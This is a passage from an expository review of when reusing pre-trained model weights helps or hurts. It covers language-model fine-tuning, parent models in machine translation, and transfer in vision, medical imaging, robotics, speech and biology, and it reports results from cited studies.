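In the crossover experiments, the fine-tuned model was still improving, only more slowly. Hernandez and colleagues found a worse case among their smallest models. With about a million weights and more than 100 million characters of Python, models trained from scratch did better than fine-tuned ones. Small fine-tuned models didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size needs to come within 1% of its best. The researchers called this ossification because the weights seemed too set to absorb new information well. It is a form of negative transfer, like the one Pratt found in 1992. But Hernandez and colleagues hadn't tuned their training settings for fine-tuning, and they thought better settings might solve the problem or large models might not have it.

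With larger models, longer pre-training can also lead to worse results after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took copies of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on science questions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and it was no better than a version with half as much pre-training.

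To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. At first, longer pre-training improved the models more than it increased this damage, but later the damage grew faster. Performance after adding noise therefore rose and then fell as pre-training got longer. Fine-tuning with a fixed step size had the same effect. Smaller steps do less damage, but they also limit how much the model can learn. So even the small weight changes typical of fine-tuning can harm a heavily pre-trained model.

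It is unclear how far this applies to larger models. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. If the decline depends on this ratio, which they didn't establish, it would begin at around 17 trillion tokens for a 7-billion-weight model. For comparison, Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion.

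At least part of the problem comes from how developers fine-tune the base model rather than from the model itself. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the abrupt switch from pre-training to fine-tuning with a gradual one, using the same OLMo-1B model. The gradual switch reduced the damage, and on one of two instruction datasets, the version with the most pre-training gave the best result overall. Mixing some pre-training data into fine-tuning also helped.

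Continued pre-training shows a milder and more regular effect. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained models in two stages, first on D₁ tokens of web text and then on D₂ tokens of code or mathematics. Across more than 450 runs, including some in which they enlarged the model between the stages, the loss followed

loss = A × D₁^−a × D₂^(−b + c log D₁) + E,

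where A, a, b, c and E are positive constants. More first-stage training gives the second stage a better start, because D₁^−a gets smaller. But it also weakens the exponent on D₂, and each tenfold increase in D₁ weakens it by the same amount. The second stage therefore starts lower and improves more slowly.

In Barnett's formula, by contrast, the benefit of extra target data falls off at the same rate however long the base model trained. Liew and Kato's version had about 30% less prediction error for code and over 60% less for models that they doubled in size by stacking layers. The slowing down that their formula describes is well supported. If the formula also holds for long enough second stages, a base model with less pre-training should eventually overtake one with more. They looked for this with up to about 2,000 tokens per weight, but random variation between runs was too large to tell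 whether it happened.

### Starting a larger model from a smaller one

A developer who already has a small model can use its weights to start a larger one, but has to fill in the additional weights the larger model needs. One option is to copy existing layers. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) instead shrink each old weight to 40% of its value, fill the new positions with zeros, and add a little random noise everywhere. The noise lets the new units learn different things, and shrinking the old weights stops them from dominating.

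This method made training faster than starting from scratch, and it did better than an older method designed to make the enlarged network initially behave exactly like the small one. But the advantage shrank with larger increases in size and disappeared beyond a certain ratio. Doubling the number of weights was the most reliable choice. The benefit was also greatest with short training, below about 20 tokens per weight, and faded after that.

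Training on roughly 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computing, but developers now often train for much longer, as with Llama 3. Mallik and colleagues tested models of up to 1.2 billion weights. Liew and Kato saw the same pattern when they enlarged a model from 0.5 to 1 billion weights. The enlarged model was ahead of one trained from scratch early on but fell behind later.

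A much larger experiment had a better result. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, started with a 17-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights to process each token. After 600 billion tokens of training, they doubled its layers, trained it on 300 billion more, doubled the number of experts, and trained the resulting 70-billion-weight model on another 100 billion. It averaged 64.17% on a set of standard tests, 6.18 points (10.6% in relative terms) higher than a model trained from scratch with the same amount of additional computing.

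That comparison leaves out the computing used to train the original 17-billion-weight model. To see how much this matters, Wang and colleagues enlarged a smaller model, from 3 to 6 billion weights, at different points in its training. With a fixed amount of extra computing, enlarging the model later gave higher accuracy. Accuracy was 42.1% when they enlarged it after 8,000 steps, 47.0% after 40,000 and 49.0% after 88,000, compared with 38.8% from scratch. The gains from waiting longer got smaller, in line with Liew and Kato's formula.

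When Wang and colleagues counted the small model's training as part of a fixed total amount of computing, most of the advantage disappeared. The enlarged models were about as good as one trained from scratch, or slightly better, except that those enlarged very late were worse because too little computing remained to train them. They advise using at least roughly as much computing to train the larger model as was used for the smaller one. Enlarging a small model is worthwhile if it already exists, but they found little reason to train one just for this purpose.

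## What has machine translation shown about reuse?

A translation system learns from sentence pairs, each the same sentence in two languages. The best-supplied language pairs have tens of millions of these, but Kocmi (2019), in *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation*, notes that most have no more than hundreds or thousands. Transfer is therefore an obvious choice for translation. Translation also suits the study of transfer, because researchers can change the parent's languages or the amount of data and measure the effect on the child.

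### A French parent for Hausa, Turkish, Uzbek and Urdu

Zoph and colleagues were the first to apply transfer learning to neural machine translation. They trained a parent model to translate French into English, using text with 300 million English words, and copied its weights into four child models. They then trained each child to translate either Hausa, Turkish, Uzbek or Urdu into English, using text with between 0.2 million and 1.8 million English words.

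The networks' main parts were an encoder that reads the source sentence, a decoder that writes the English one word at a time, and an attention mechanism that lets the decoder look back at particular source words. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers called its embedding. The parent had no embeddings for Uzbek words, so Zoph and colleagues gave each one the embedding of a random French word and relied on training to correct the mismatch.

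They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. The last column below shows the scores after two standard improvements, combining eight models and replacing unknown words.

| Source language | English words in training text | Statistical system | Neural, random start | Neural, French parent | With both improvements |
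|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.0 million | 23.7 | 16.8 | 21.3 | 24.0 |
| Turkish | 1.4 million | 20.4 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 18.7 |
| Uzbek | 1.8 million | 17.9 | 10.7 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Urdu | 0.2 million | 17.9 | 5.2 | 13.8 | 14.5 |

The French parent raised scores by 5.6 points on average, and most for Urdu, which had the least data. But the older statistical system, which relied on counts of word sequences and grammatical patterns, still scored higher than the plain transferred model in all four languages. With the improvements, the neural system scored higher only in Hausa.

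Zoph and colleagues also used the child models to re-rank 1,000 candidate translations of each sentence from the statistical system. This raised that system's scores by 1.1 to 1.6 points. But most of that gain didn't depend on transfer. Neural models trained from random weights gave nearly the same improvement in three languages, and the French parent added the most in Urdu, at 0.9 points.

### Why the French parent helped

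By the end of training, the Uzbek model that started from random weights predicted its training text about as well as the transferred model did. On new text, however, its perplexity was 22.4, compared with 14.3 for the transferred model. (Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) Transfer reduced overfitting because the transferred model stayed close to the working translation model it started from.

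Zoph and colleagues tested whether the child had only learned better English, which it could have done without any French. They trained three parents on the English half of the data alone. The Uzbek child scored 10.7 BLEU from scratch and 14.4 with the French-English parent. With an ordinary English language model as its parent, it scored 12.9, so English alone accounted for 2.2 of the 3.7 points gained. A parent that had learned to put scrambled English back in order made almost no difference (10.8), and one that had learned to copy English sentences lowered the score to 5.3. Zoph and colleagues rightly conclude that the child also uses what the parent learned about translation.

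They then froze different parts of the network to see which ones needed to change in the child model. In each row of this table, one more part is trained than in the row above. The scores are for Uzbek on development data, a separate set used for choosing settings.

| Parts that the child could change | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Uzbek word embeddings | 7.7 |
| + encoder | 11.8 |
| + decoder | 14.2 |
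| + attention | 15.0 |
| + English input embeddings | 14.7 |
| + English output embeddings | 13.7 |

Retraining only the Uzbek embeddings and freezing the rest of the French model achieved half of the best score. Retraining all the weights scored 1.3 points lower than keeping the English embeddings fixed, presumably because further training on 1.8 million words degraded embeddings already trained on 300 million. For Turkish, freezing the attention mechanism as well worked slightly better, so the right amount of freezing varies from case to case.

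The similarity between the parent's language and the new one also mattered, but much less than having a parent at all. With a small Spanish-English collection of 2.5 million words, a model trained from scratch scored 16.4. A German parent raised this to 29.8. A French parent, trained on the same amount of text, raised it to 31.0, only 1.2 points higher, although French is much closer to Spanish than German is.

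In a more extreme test, Zoph and colleagues invented a language by shuffling the French vocabulary, so that "internationale", for example, became "pomme". The invented language kept French word order and the relations between words. With 1.8 million words of training text, the French parent raised the score for translation from this language by 6.7 points, from 13.3 to 20.0. The same parent raised the Uzbek score by 4.3 points on their figures, or 3.7 if both Uzbek scores come from the test set. A parent with matching grammar is therefore more useful, even when the child has to relearn the meaning of every word.

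### Does the parent have to be a related language?

Nguyen and Chiang (2017), in *Transfer Learning across Low-Resource, Related Languages for Neural Machine Translation*, started with a parent model that translated Uzbek into English and was trained on only about 100,000 sentence pairs. They reused it for child models that translated Turkish and Uyghur, which belong to the same language family as Uzbek. Nguyen and Chiang first used whole words, as Zoph and colleagues had, and most of the gains were too small to be statistically significant.

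Related words rarely match exactly. Turkish has "poliklinikte" where Uzbek has "poliklinikasi", and a system based on whole words treats them as unconnected. Nguyen and Chiang therefore split words into frequent fragments, or subwords, after converting the Uyghur text to Latin letters. This raised the share of the vocabulary that also appeared in the parent's from 4% to 59% for Turkish and from under 1% to 57% for Uyghur. Each shared fragment kept its embedding. Transfer now added 0.8 points for Turkish (12.4 to 13.2) and 4.3 for Uyghur (11.1 to 15.4), even though splitting the words had already greatly improved the models without a parent.

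A year later, Kocmi and Bojar (2018), in *Trivial Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, dropped nearly all the special steps. They built one subword vocabulary for all the languages involved, trained the parent, and then swapped its training data for the child's. Their main child language was Estonian, with 800,000 sentence pairs. Estonian is closely related to Finnish but not to Czech or Russian, and Russian also uses a different alphabet.

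| Parent's other language | Parent's sentence pairs | English to Estonian | Estonian to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parent | – | 17.03 | 21.74 |
| Finnish | 2.8 million | 19.74 | 24.18 |
| Russian | 12.6 million | 20.09 | 23.54 |
| Czech | 40.1 million | 20.41 | not tested |

For translation into Estonian, the parent models rank by the size of their datasets, and Kocmi and Bojar conclude that size matters more than relatedness. But for translation from Estonian, the related Finnish parent beat the Russian one with less than a quarter of the data. A related parent language may help most when the new language is the source, but one comparison is too little to establish that.

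Some benefit remained when parent and child had no language in common. Four parents that translated between Arabic, Russian, French and Spanish each improved Estonian-to-English translation by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and three of the four gains were statistically significant. Kocmi and Bojar also checked the words that the better English-to-Estonian models got right and the model without a parent missed. These were ordinary Estonian words, not Czech or Russian ones.

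Models that started from the Finnish parent needed much less Estonian data. Kocmi and Bojar cut the Estonian data in steps and compared models with and without the parent. With 10,000 sentence pairs, the parent raised the score from 1.95 to 12.46. With 50,000 pairs, the model with the parent scored 15.95, higher than the 14.94 scored by a model trained from scratch on 400,000 pairs.

A parent model trained on less data than the child could make the child worse. Starting a Czech-to-English model from a Slovak one with about a tenth of the data lowered its score from 29.61 to 28.20, even though the two languages are very similar. Despite this negative transfer, Kocmi's thesis lists among its findings that transfer in translation lacks the negative effects known from other fields. That conclusion seems safe only when the parent has more data than the child.

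The third study of parent choice, *In Neural Machine Translation, What Does Transfer Learning Transfer?* (Aji, Bogoychev and colleagues, 2020), used German and Russian parents, translating to or from English, for children that translated Burmese, Indonesian and Turkish into English. With 18,000 Burmese sentence pairs, the score rose from 4.0 without a parent to between 17.1 and 17.8 with any of the parents. The choice of parent also made little difference for Indonesian and Turkish. But German and Russian are unrelated to all three child languages, so these results show only that one large unrelated parent is about as good as another.

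These studies largely agree about the size of the parent's dataset. They disagree about relatedness mainly because few of them varied it while holding size constant. Zoph and colleagues did so for Spanish and found a small advantage for the closer language. Nguyen and Chiang had no unrelated parent of the same size for comparison, and Kocmi and Bojar's unrelated parents were always much larger. It seems reasonable for a developer to take the largest good parent available and prefer a related one when sizes are similar, using a shared vocabulary so that common words keep their embeddings. Longpre and colleagues found that the languages in most pairs interfered with each other, but this doesn't contradict that advice because their scores come from training on two languages at once.

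How closely two languages are related may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, Stap (2025) studied models trained on many languages together and found that languages helped each other more when the network represented their sentences similarly. The best predictor of this similarity was how many of the same sentences the training data contained in both languages, which mattered more than how closely related the languages were. Stap then added a term to the loss that rewards similar representations of matching sentences, and translation from languages with little data improved substantially.

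### What the weights carry

Aji and colleagues also tested copying the embeddings and the inner layers (the rest of the network) separately. Models trained from scratch scored 14.5 on average across their three child languages and two of the parents. Copying only the embeddings lowered the average to 13.7, while copying only the inner layers raised it to 18.3 and copying both raised it to 21.7.

The embeddings helped only if they went to the right words. When Aji and colleagues assigned them at random, the average was 19.0, barely better than leaving them out. When each subword that existed in both vocabularies kept its own embedding, the average was 21.7. Zoph and colleagues had thought that training could untangle a random assignment by itself, because using a dictionary to give Uzbek words the embeddings of similar French ones sped up early training but made little difference by the end.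 A difference in design probably explains part of the disagreement. Zoph and colleagues had separate embeddings for the two languages and left the English ones in place, while Aji and colleagues used a single table for both, so a random assignment scrambled the English words too.

The inner layers carry something more general than knowledge of any language. Before fine-tuning, a German-English parent that received Indonesian text mostly copied it, word for word and in order. Aji and colleagues suspected that this habit of moving through a sentence in step with the source was part of what the child inherited, so they trained parents on artificial tasks that required little else. These are the scores for the Burmese child:

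| What the parent learned | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No parent | 4.0 |
| Copying random sequences of symbols | 6.2 |
| Replacing each random symbol with a fixed partner | 7.9 |
| Copying Chinese sentences | 8.3 |
| Copying English sentences | 10.4 |
| Recovering English after a fixed swap of every word | 12.3 |
| Translating German into English | 17.8 |

Even a parent trained on no human language was better than no parent. Training the parent on real text helped more, and training it on real translation helped most, by a wide margin. The copying parent helped here, although it had made Zoph's Uzbek child worse, and Aji and colleagues attribute the difference to the single embedding table. However, Burmese is the most favourable case. For Turkish, with 415,000 sentence pairs, about half of them produced by machine, the artificial parents made training faster but hardly changed the final score.

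With plenty of data, even a parent model trained on real translation saves only training time. An English-to-German model that started from an English-to-Russian one ended at 35.7 BLEU, compared with 35.6 from scratch, but it reached 34 BLEU in 34,000 training steps instead of 48,000. Skipping the warm-up, an initial phase of training with small weight updates, cut this to 22,000 steps. A model that started from random weights learned nothing without a warm-up. These figures don't include the training of the parent.

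### One parent for two hundred languages

Developers no longer need to train a parent model for each new language. Meta's NLLB (No Language Left Behind), published in 2022, is a family of models that each translate among about 200 languages with a single set of weights. Training on all the languages together can help those with little data, and anyone can then fine-tune the finished model on a language it lacks.

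NLLB has held up well against newer open models. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026), NLLB models had the highest chrF++ scores of those tested in all six directions between Esperanto and English, Spanish or Catalan. chrF++ resembles BLEU but also counts matching runs of letters, so it gives credit for a nearly correct word ending. From English into Esperanto, the best NLLB model scored 60.0 and Llama 3.1, a general language model with 8 billion weights, scored 55.4. In a small human comparison of three systems translating between Spanish and Esperanto, annotators picked NLLB's translation as the best about half the time.

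The comparison excluded commercial systems, and its largest language model had 9 billion weights. Esperanto also has far more data than the languages Zoph and colleagues worked with, about 45 million sentence pairs with English after filtering. That explains why a model with only 61 million weights, trained from scratch on up to 5 million pairs per language, scored 55.1 from English into Esperanto, almost the same as Llama.

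For very small languages, fine-tuning NLLB is still the usual method. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues, 2026) reviews five years of contests on Indigenous languages of the Americas and finds that fine-tuning NLLB is the strongest approach for translating into them. In 2025, only one team beat the organisers' fine-tuned NLLB model, in one language and by less than a point.

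But the results vary widely. Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez (2025), in *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages*, fine-tuned NLLB on two related languages of Brazil, Guarani Mbya and Nheengatu. Before fine-tuning, NLLB translated both about equally poorly into Portuguese, scoring 15.8 and 17.3 on chrF, the version of the measure that counts only letters. Afterwards, Guarani Mbya scored 40.2 and Nheengatu 66.9. An NLLB model five times as large gave almost the same scores. Nheengatu had twice as many sentence pairs (6,699 compared with 3,319), but its score fell to the level of Guarani Mbya only when the researchers cut its data to extremely small amounts.

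Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that the gap in results comes from the languages themselves. Nheengatu spread as a common language of the Amazon and has simpler word forms than Guarani Mbya. If they are right, these traits matter more here than relatedness, because Guarani Mbya did worse even though NLLB had already been trained on its close relative, Paraguayan Guarani.

The test sentences may be just as important. The Nheengatu sentences averaged 4.6 words, compared with 6.5 for Guarani Mbya, and many of the Nheengatu translations were nearly perfect. Carraro and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB on a larger Nheengatu collection and tested it on different kinds of text. For translation from Portuguese, the chrF++ score was about 64 on dictionary examples, 45 to 47 on conversation and 32 on articles of the Brazilian constitution. Scores within a single language can therefore differ as much as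 the scores for the two languages did.

Carraro and colleagues also found that the kind of training text mattered more than the size of the base model. Adding transcribed conversation to the training text raised the score on speech by 24 to 27 points and left scores on the written tests almost unchanged. A larger NLLB model improved translation into Portuguese, but not translation of legal text or speech into Nheengatu. Adding Guarani-Spanish sentence pairs didn't help, even though Guarani is related to Nheengatu.

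### General language models as translators

The newest translation systems, including Meta's successor to NLLB, start from general language models. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes models derived from Llama 3 that cover more than 1,600 languages, partly through continued pre-training on multilingual text. Versions with 1 to 8 billion weights matched or beat a general model with 70 billion.

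They emphasise that many models can work out roughly what a sentence in a small language means, because it resembles languages the models handle better, but can't write a usable sentence in it. When Alastruey and colleagues tested translation of the Bible from English into 1,560 languages, existing models' output often didn't resemble the target language at all. Meta's new models give better-than-trivial translations from all 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. By the team's own measure, the new models understand just over 400 sufficiently well, twice as many as earlier models.

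Fine-tuning a general model for translation can also weaken some of its abilities. Stap fine-tuned models with 7 to 65 billion weights on sentence pairs, and their ordinary translations improved. But the models became worse at tasks where language models had been better than dedicated translation systems, such as adjusting the formality of a translation and picking up specialised vocabulary from a few examples. The decline began with as few as 18,000 examples. Mixing in text in a single language preserved more of these abilities and gave better translations overall. In other experiments across 132 translation directions, Stap found that fine-tuning on the most varied set of languages worked best, even for language pairs that a narrower training set also included.

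Prompting avoids this drawback, but with small models, adding a translation into a related language helps little once the prompt includes example translations. Ramasethu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?*, asked models with 7 and 8 billion weights to translate English into Konkani, a language of western India. Given only the instruction, the models often drifted into Marathi or Hindi. Adding similar sentences and their translations to the prompt helped a great deal. Also including a translation of the sentence into Marathi, a close relative of Konkani, raised the 8-billion-weight model's chrF++ score only from 29.6 to 30.3. For Tunisian Arabic, a translation into standard Arabic gave no consistent benefit.

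Much larger commercial models now offer an alternative to fine-tuning. Fine-tuned multilingual models dominated earlier editions of a yearly contest on languages of north-eastern India, but a recent entry, *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026), instead prompts Google's Gemini with examples retrieved for each sentence. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a comparison of OpenAI models with NLLB over 40 languages. A judge model, GPT-5.4, compared pairs of translations without system labels. It preferred GPT-5.2-chat's translation to NLLB's 94.8% of the time, and that of the older GPT-4.1 88.3% of the time.

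This doesn't contradict the Esperanto result, which involved much smaller language models. The margin is probably overstated, though, because the judge model came from the same company as the winner. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) point out in *M-GATE* that judge models tend to favour their own output and are least reliable in languages with little data.

One way to avoid this problem is to translate an English sentence into another language and back, so that the judge only has to compare two English texts. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on languages with plenty of data and 79.4 on those with little. The next-best model, Qwen3.5, scored 64.4 on the languages with little data, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 27.8.

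Burkert and colleagues at the translation company RWS tested more than 50 models on round-trip translation through 29 languages. Quality very closely followed the amount of text available. A model's quality in a language had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of that language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. English makes up 41% of the archive and Guarani about 0.001%. The gap between large and small languages is narrowing with each generation of models.

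A bad translation can still produce a good round trip, since a model may recover the English meaning from a clumsy or ungrammatical sentence. When Burkert and colleagues asked the models to spot grammatical errors, the best scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score exaggerates the weakness, because linguists had picked those sentences after other models had misjudged them. The study also left out languages without a settled spelling, which would have excluded Nheengatu, since it has at least four competing spelling systems.

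## In which other fields does reuse help, and where does it fail?

In other fields, as in translation, reuse helps most when target data is scarce. How much it helps is harder to measure, because a pre-trained model often differs from the models it is compared with in design as well as in starting weights. The cleanest test is to train the same network twice on the same target data, once from pre-trained weights and once from random ones, and to repeat this with different amounts of data. The network that starts from random weights must also be trained long enough. Computer vision researchers ran several large comparisons of this kind in 2018 and 2019.

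### Photographs

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 network designs on 12 photo datasets of 2,040 to 75,750 training images each. Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations of design and dataset. Networks that scored higher on ImageNet also did better after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.55 when the same designs started from random weights, so a high ImageNet score partly reflects a design that helps even without the pre-trained weights.

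Fine-tuning sometimes improved accuracy only slightly. One network identified the make, model and year of cars with 93.3% accuracy after fine-tuning and 92.7% when trained from scratch. For aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet contains more car photographs than the car dataset, but it sorts them into only 10 broad categories, compared with 196 in the target task. The time savings were larger, as fine-tuning needed an average of 26 passes through the data to get close to the best result, compared with 444 for training from scratch.

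He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, studied a harder task, finding every object in a photograph and drawing a box around it. With 118,000 training images and a typical training length, the pre-trained network scored 40.3 and the one from scratch 36.8 on average precision, a measure from 0 to 100. When both trained three times as long, the difference disappeared. He and colleagues then cut the number of images, using settings chosen to suit the pre-trained network:

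| Training images | Pre-trained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 10,000 images, training from scratch took 220,000 steps to match what fine-tuning achieved in 60,000. With 1,000 images, it never caught up, and choosing settings to suit the random start raised its score only to 5.4. Factors other than the number of images also matter. On another dataset, with 15,000 images but far fewer objects in each, the network trained from scratch scored 77.6 after eight times as many steps as the pre-trained network, which scored 82.7.

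He and colleagues argue that it is fair to train the network that starts from scratch for longer, since the pre-trained network had already seen over a million images about a hundred times each. That is reasonable for judging what a network can learn from the target data alone, but not for judging how much training a developer saves by downloading the weights for free.

### Medical images

Medical diagnosis often depends on small local details, such as red dots on the retina, while ImageNet photographs usually have one obvious subject. In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether ImageNet weights still help with medical images. They trained networks on about 250,000 photographs of the retina to detect diabetic eye disease, and measured AUC, the chance that a network rates a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A standard network, ResNet-50, scored 96.7%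 with ImageNet weights and 96.4% without. On chest X-rays, ImageNet weights gave slightly better results for two of five conditions and slightly worse for the other three. ImageNet weights may therefore have contributed little to CheXNet's accuracy.

Pre-trained weights helped more when there was less data. They improved ResNet-50's results on retina images by 2.4 points with 5,000 images, 1.5 with 10,000, 0.4 with 50,000 and 0.1 with 100,000. But a network about a third of its size gained only 0.3 points with 5,000 images, and it did better than ResNet-50 when both started from random weights. Part of the gain from pre-training therefore comes from compensating for a network that is too large for its data.

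Much of the remaining benefit didn't depend on visual features. Raghu and colleagues gave ResNet-50 random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as the ImageNet pre-trained weights. With 10,000 images, this raised its score from 93.3% to 94.4%, compared with 94.8% for the pre-trained weights themselves.

Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) found much larger gains for retinal images in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, which compared pre-trained and randomly initialised networks on four tasks. The average gain in accuracy ranged from 5.2 to 18.4 points, and was at least 9 points even on the two largest datasets, which each had more than 110,000 images.

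Several differences help explain the disagreement. Accuracy can change much more than AUC. In one of the four tasks, pre-training added 5.2 points of accuracy but only 0.6 points of AUC. Isztl and colleagues also averaged over eight or nine pre-trained models but only four trained from scratch, so their averages compare different sets of designs. Where the designs did match, the gain varied widely. With 2,264 images, pre-training added 20.3 points for SwinV2-tiny and 4.2 for ConvNeXtV2-tiny, a network of similar size. SwinV2 is a transformer, which usually needs more data than older image networks because its design builds in fewer assumptions about images.

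Pre-training on medical images had a limited benefit in a four-task comparison by Isztl and colleagues. RETFound, a model with 303 million weights pre-trained on retinal images, was the best choice only for the hardest task, grading diabetic eye disease. On the other three, networks pre-trained on ImageNet and less than a tenth of RETFound's size did as well or better.

The case for medical pre-training is stronger for three-dimensional scans. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pre-trained two networks on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans, then tested how well they outlined organs and tumours. The tests used the Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline from 0 to 100. Across 34 datasets, the better network averaged 1.9 points more than nnU-Net, a widely used system that adjusts its design to each dataset and trains from scratch. None of the earlier medical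 base models in the comparison beat nnU-Net. With only 10 training scans, the advantage over training from scratch was about 3 points.

Reuse also saved computation. With 15% of the usual fine-tuning, the network reached 99% of its full performance and still beat networks that had trained from scratch for the full time. These figures exclude the computation used for pre-training. Harsy and colleagues did not test whether the models work equally well for different groups of patients.

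### Robot control

Robots often learn a task from demonstrations in which a person steers them by remote control. Demonstrations take time to record, so needing fewer of them for a new task is valuable. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute pre-trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering many tasks. The team then compared fine-tuned copies with models of the same design trained from scratch on one task. The people running the tests on real robots didn't know which model they were testing.

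On five complicated simulated tasks that were not in the pre-training data, the fine-tuned model needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match the model trained from scratch. When a real robot set a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations completed more of the steps than one trained from scratch on all of them.

The gain can be larger still when a task is almost impossible to learn from its own data. *CogACT2* (2026) describes a model pre-trained partly on recordings of human hands and then fine-tuned to control a robotic hand. The model unscrewed bottle caps in 53.3% of attempts and picked up playing cards in 60.0%. Without this pre-training, the same model never succeeded at either task. For loading workpieces, the pre-training raised the success rate only from 83.3% to 86.7%.

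Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, found that a model trained from scratch can overtake a pre-trained one when both are given more demonstrations. A cheap robot arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. With 12 demonstrations, the pre-trained model π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts, while ACT, a smaller model trained from scratch, succeeded in one. With 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 of 40, while π0.5 stayed near 70%.

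This resembles the crossover that Longpre and colleagues found for languages, but it is weaker evidence because the two robot models have different designs. Cowling also fine-tuned π0.5 for only 6,000 steps, while the usual examples run for 20,000 or more, and ACT's image-processing layers started from ImageNet weights. The fine-tuning method mattered a lot. π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts with a LoRA adapter that trained 0.07% of the weights, and in 130 of 200 when Cowling instead trained the whole part of the model that produces movements.

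### Speech, proteins and cells

For speech recognition in languages with little training data, most published figures compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) cites a test of OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of speech in 99 languages. In seven such languages, fine-tuning lowered Whisper's word error rate from between 48% and over 90% to between 12% and 45%. For Pashto, the error rate before fine-tuning was above 100%, which is possible because extra words count as errors, and the output was in Arabic, Dari or Urdu script. These results show that fine-tuning is necessary, but they don't show how well a model could do without Whisper's weights.

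*CAMÕES* (2025), a study of European Portuguese, comes closer to that comparison. Some of its models are described as trained from scratch but receive speech through a network pre-trained on other recordings. These models did much better than a version that received plain sound measurements, and the best came within 2 percentage points of the best fine-tuned Whisper model.

In biology, the benefit of pre-training depends heavily on the network's design. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) compares models that predict how each part of a protein folds. An older model, ProtBERT, was competitive after pre-training but close to guessing when trained from random weights. Several newer designs still learned something useful without pre-training. For classifying images of single cells, *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) reports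 a more even gain across designs. Pre-training raised accuracy from 88.0% to 91.4% for one network and from 87.8% to 90.5% for a very different one.

### When reuse makes results worse

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *EMG-FM-Bench*, documented negative transfer in models that read the electrical activity of muscles, for example to recognise a hand gesture. They took nine models pre-trained on other kinds of measurements over time and fine-tuned each on 19 muscle datasets. They also trained the same designs from random weights, with the same data and a limit of 50 passes through it. Pre-training improved accuracy in 106 of 171 comparisons, by 3.3 points on average overall, but the models differed enormously. These are the average accuracies for five of them:

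| Model | Weights | Pre-trained | From scratch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 Small | 28 million | 54.3 | 38.2 | +16.1 |
| MOMENT Small | 40 million | 60.1 | 57.4 | +2.7 |
| BRANT | over 500 million | 22.8 | 20.8 | +2.0 |
| Lag-Llama | 2.45 million | 38.0 | 42.6 | −4.6 |
| MOMENT Base | 125 million | 46.8 | 57.3 | −10.5 |

Fine-tuning probably caused part of the harm to MOMENT Base. When Wu and colleagues froze its pre-trained weights and trained only a new last layer, it scored 52.2, better than after full fine-tuning. The pre-trained weights therefore held useful features that full fine-tuning damaged or failed to use. Gentler fine-tuning might recover some of the loss, but even the frozen version did worse than a model trained from scratch.

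The TRI team saw a similar failure in a simulated task, turning a cup upside down. The fine-tuned model succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 attempts, and in 89 of them the robot never left its starting position. The pre-trained model did much better before fine-tuning, so its original weights can't fully explain the failure.

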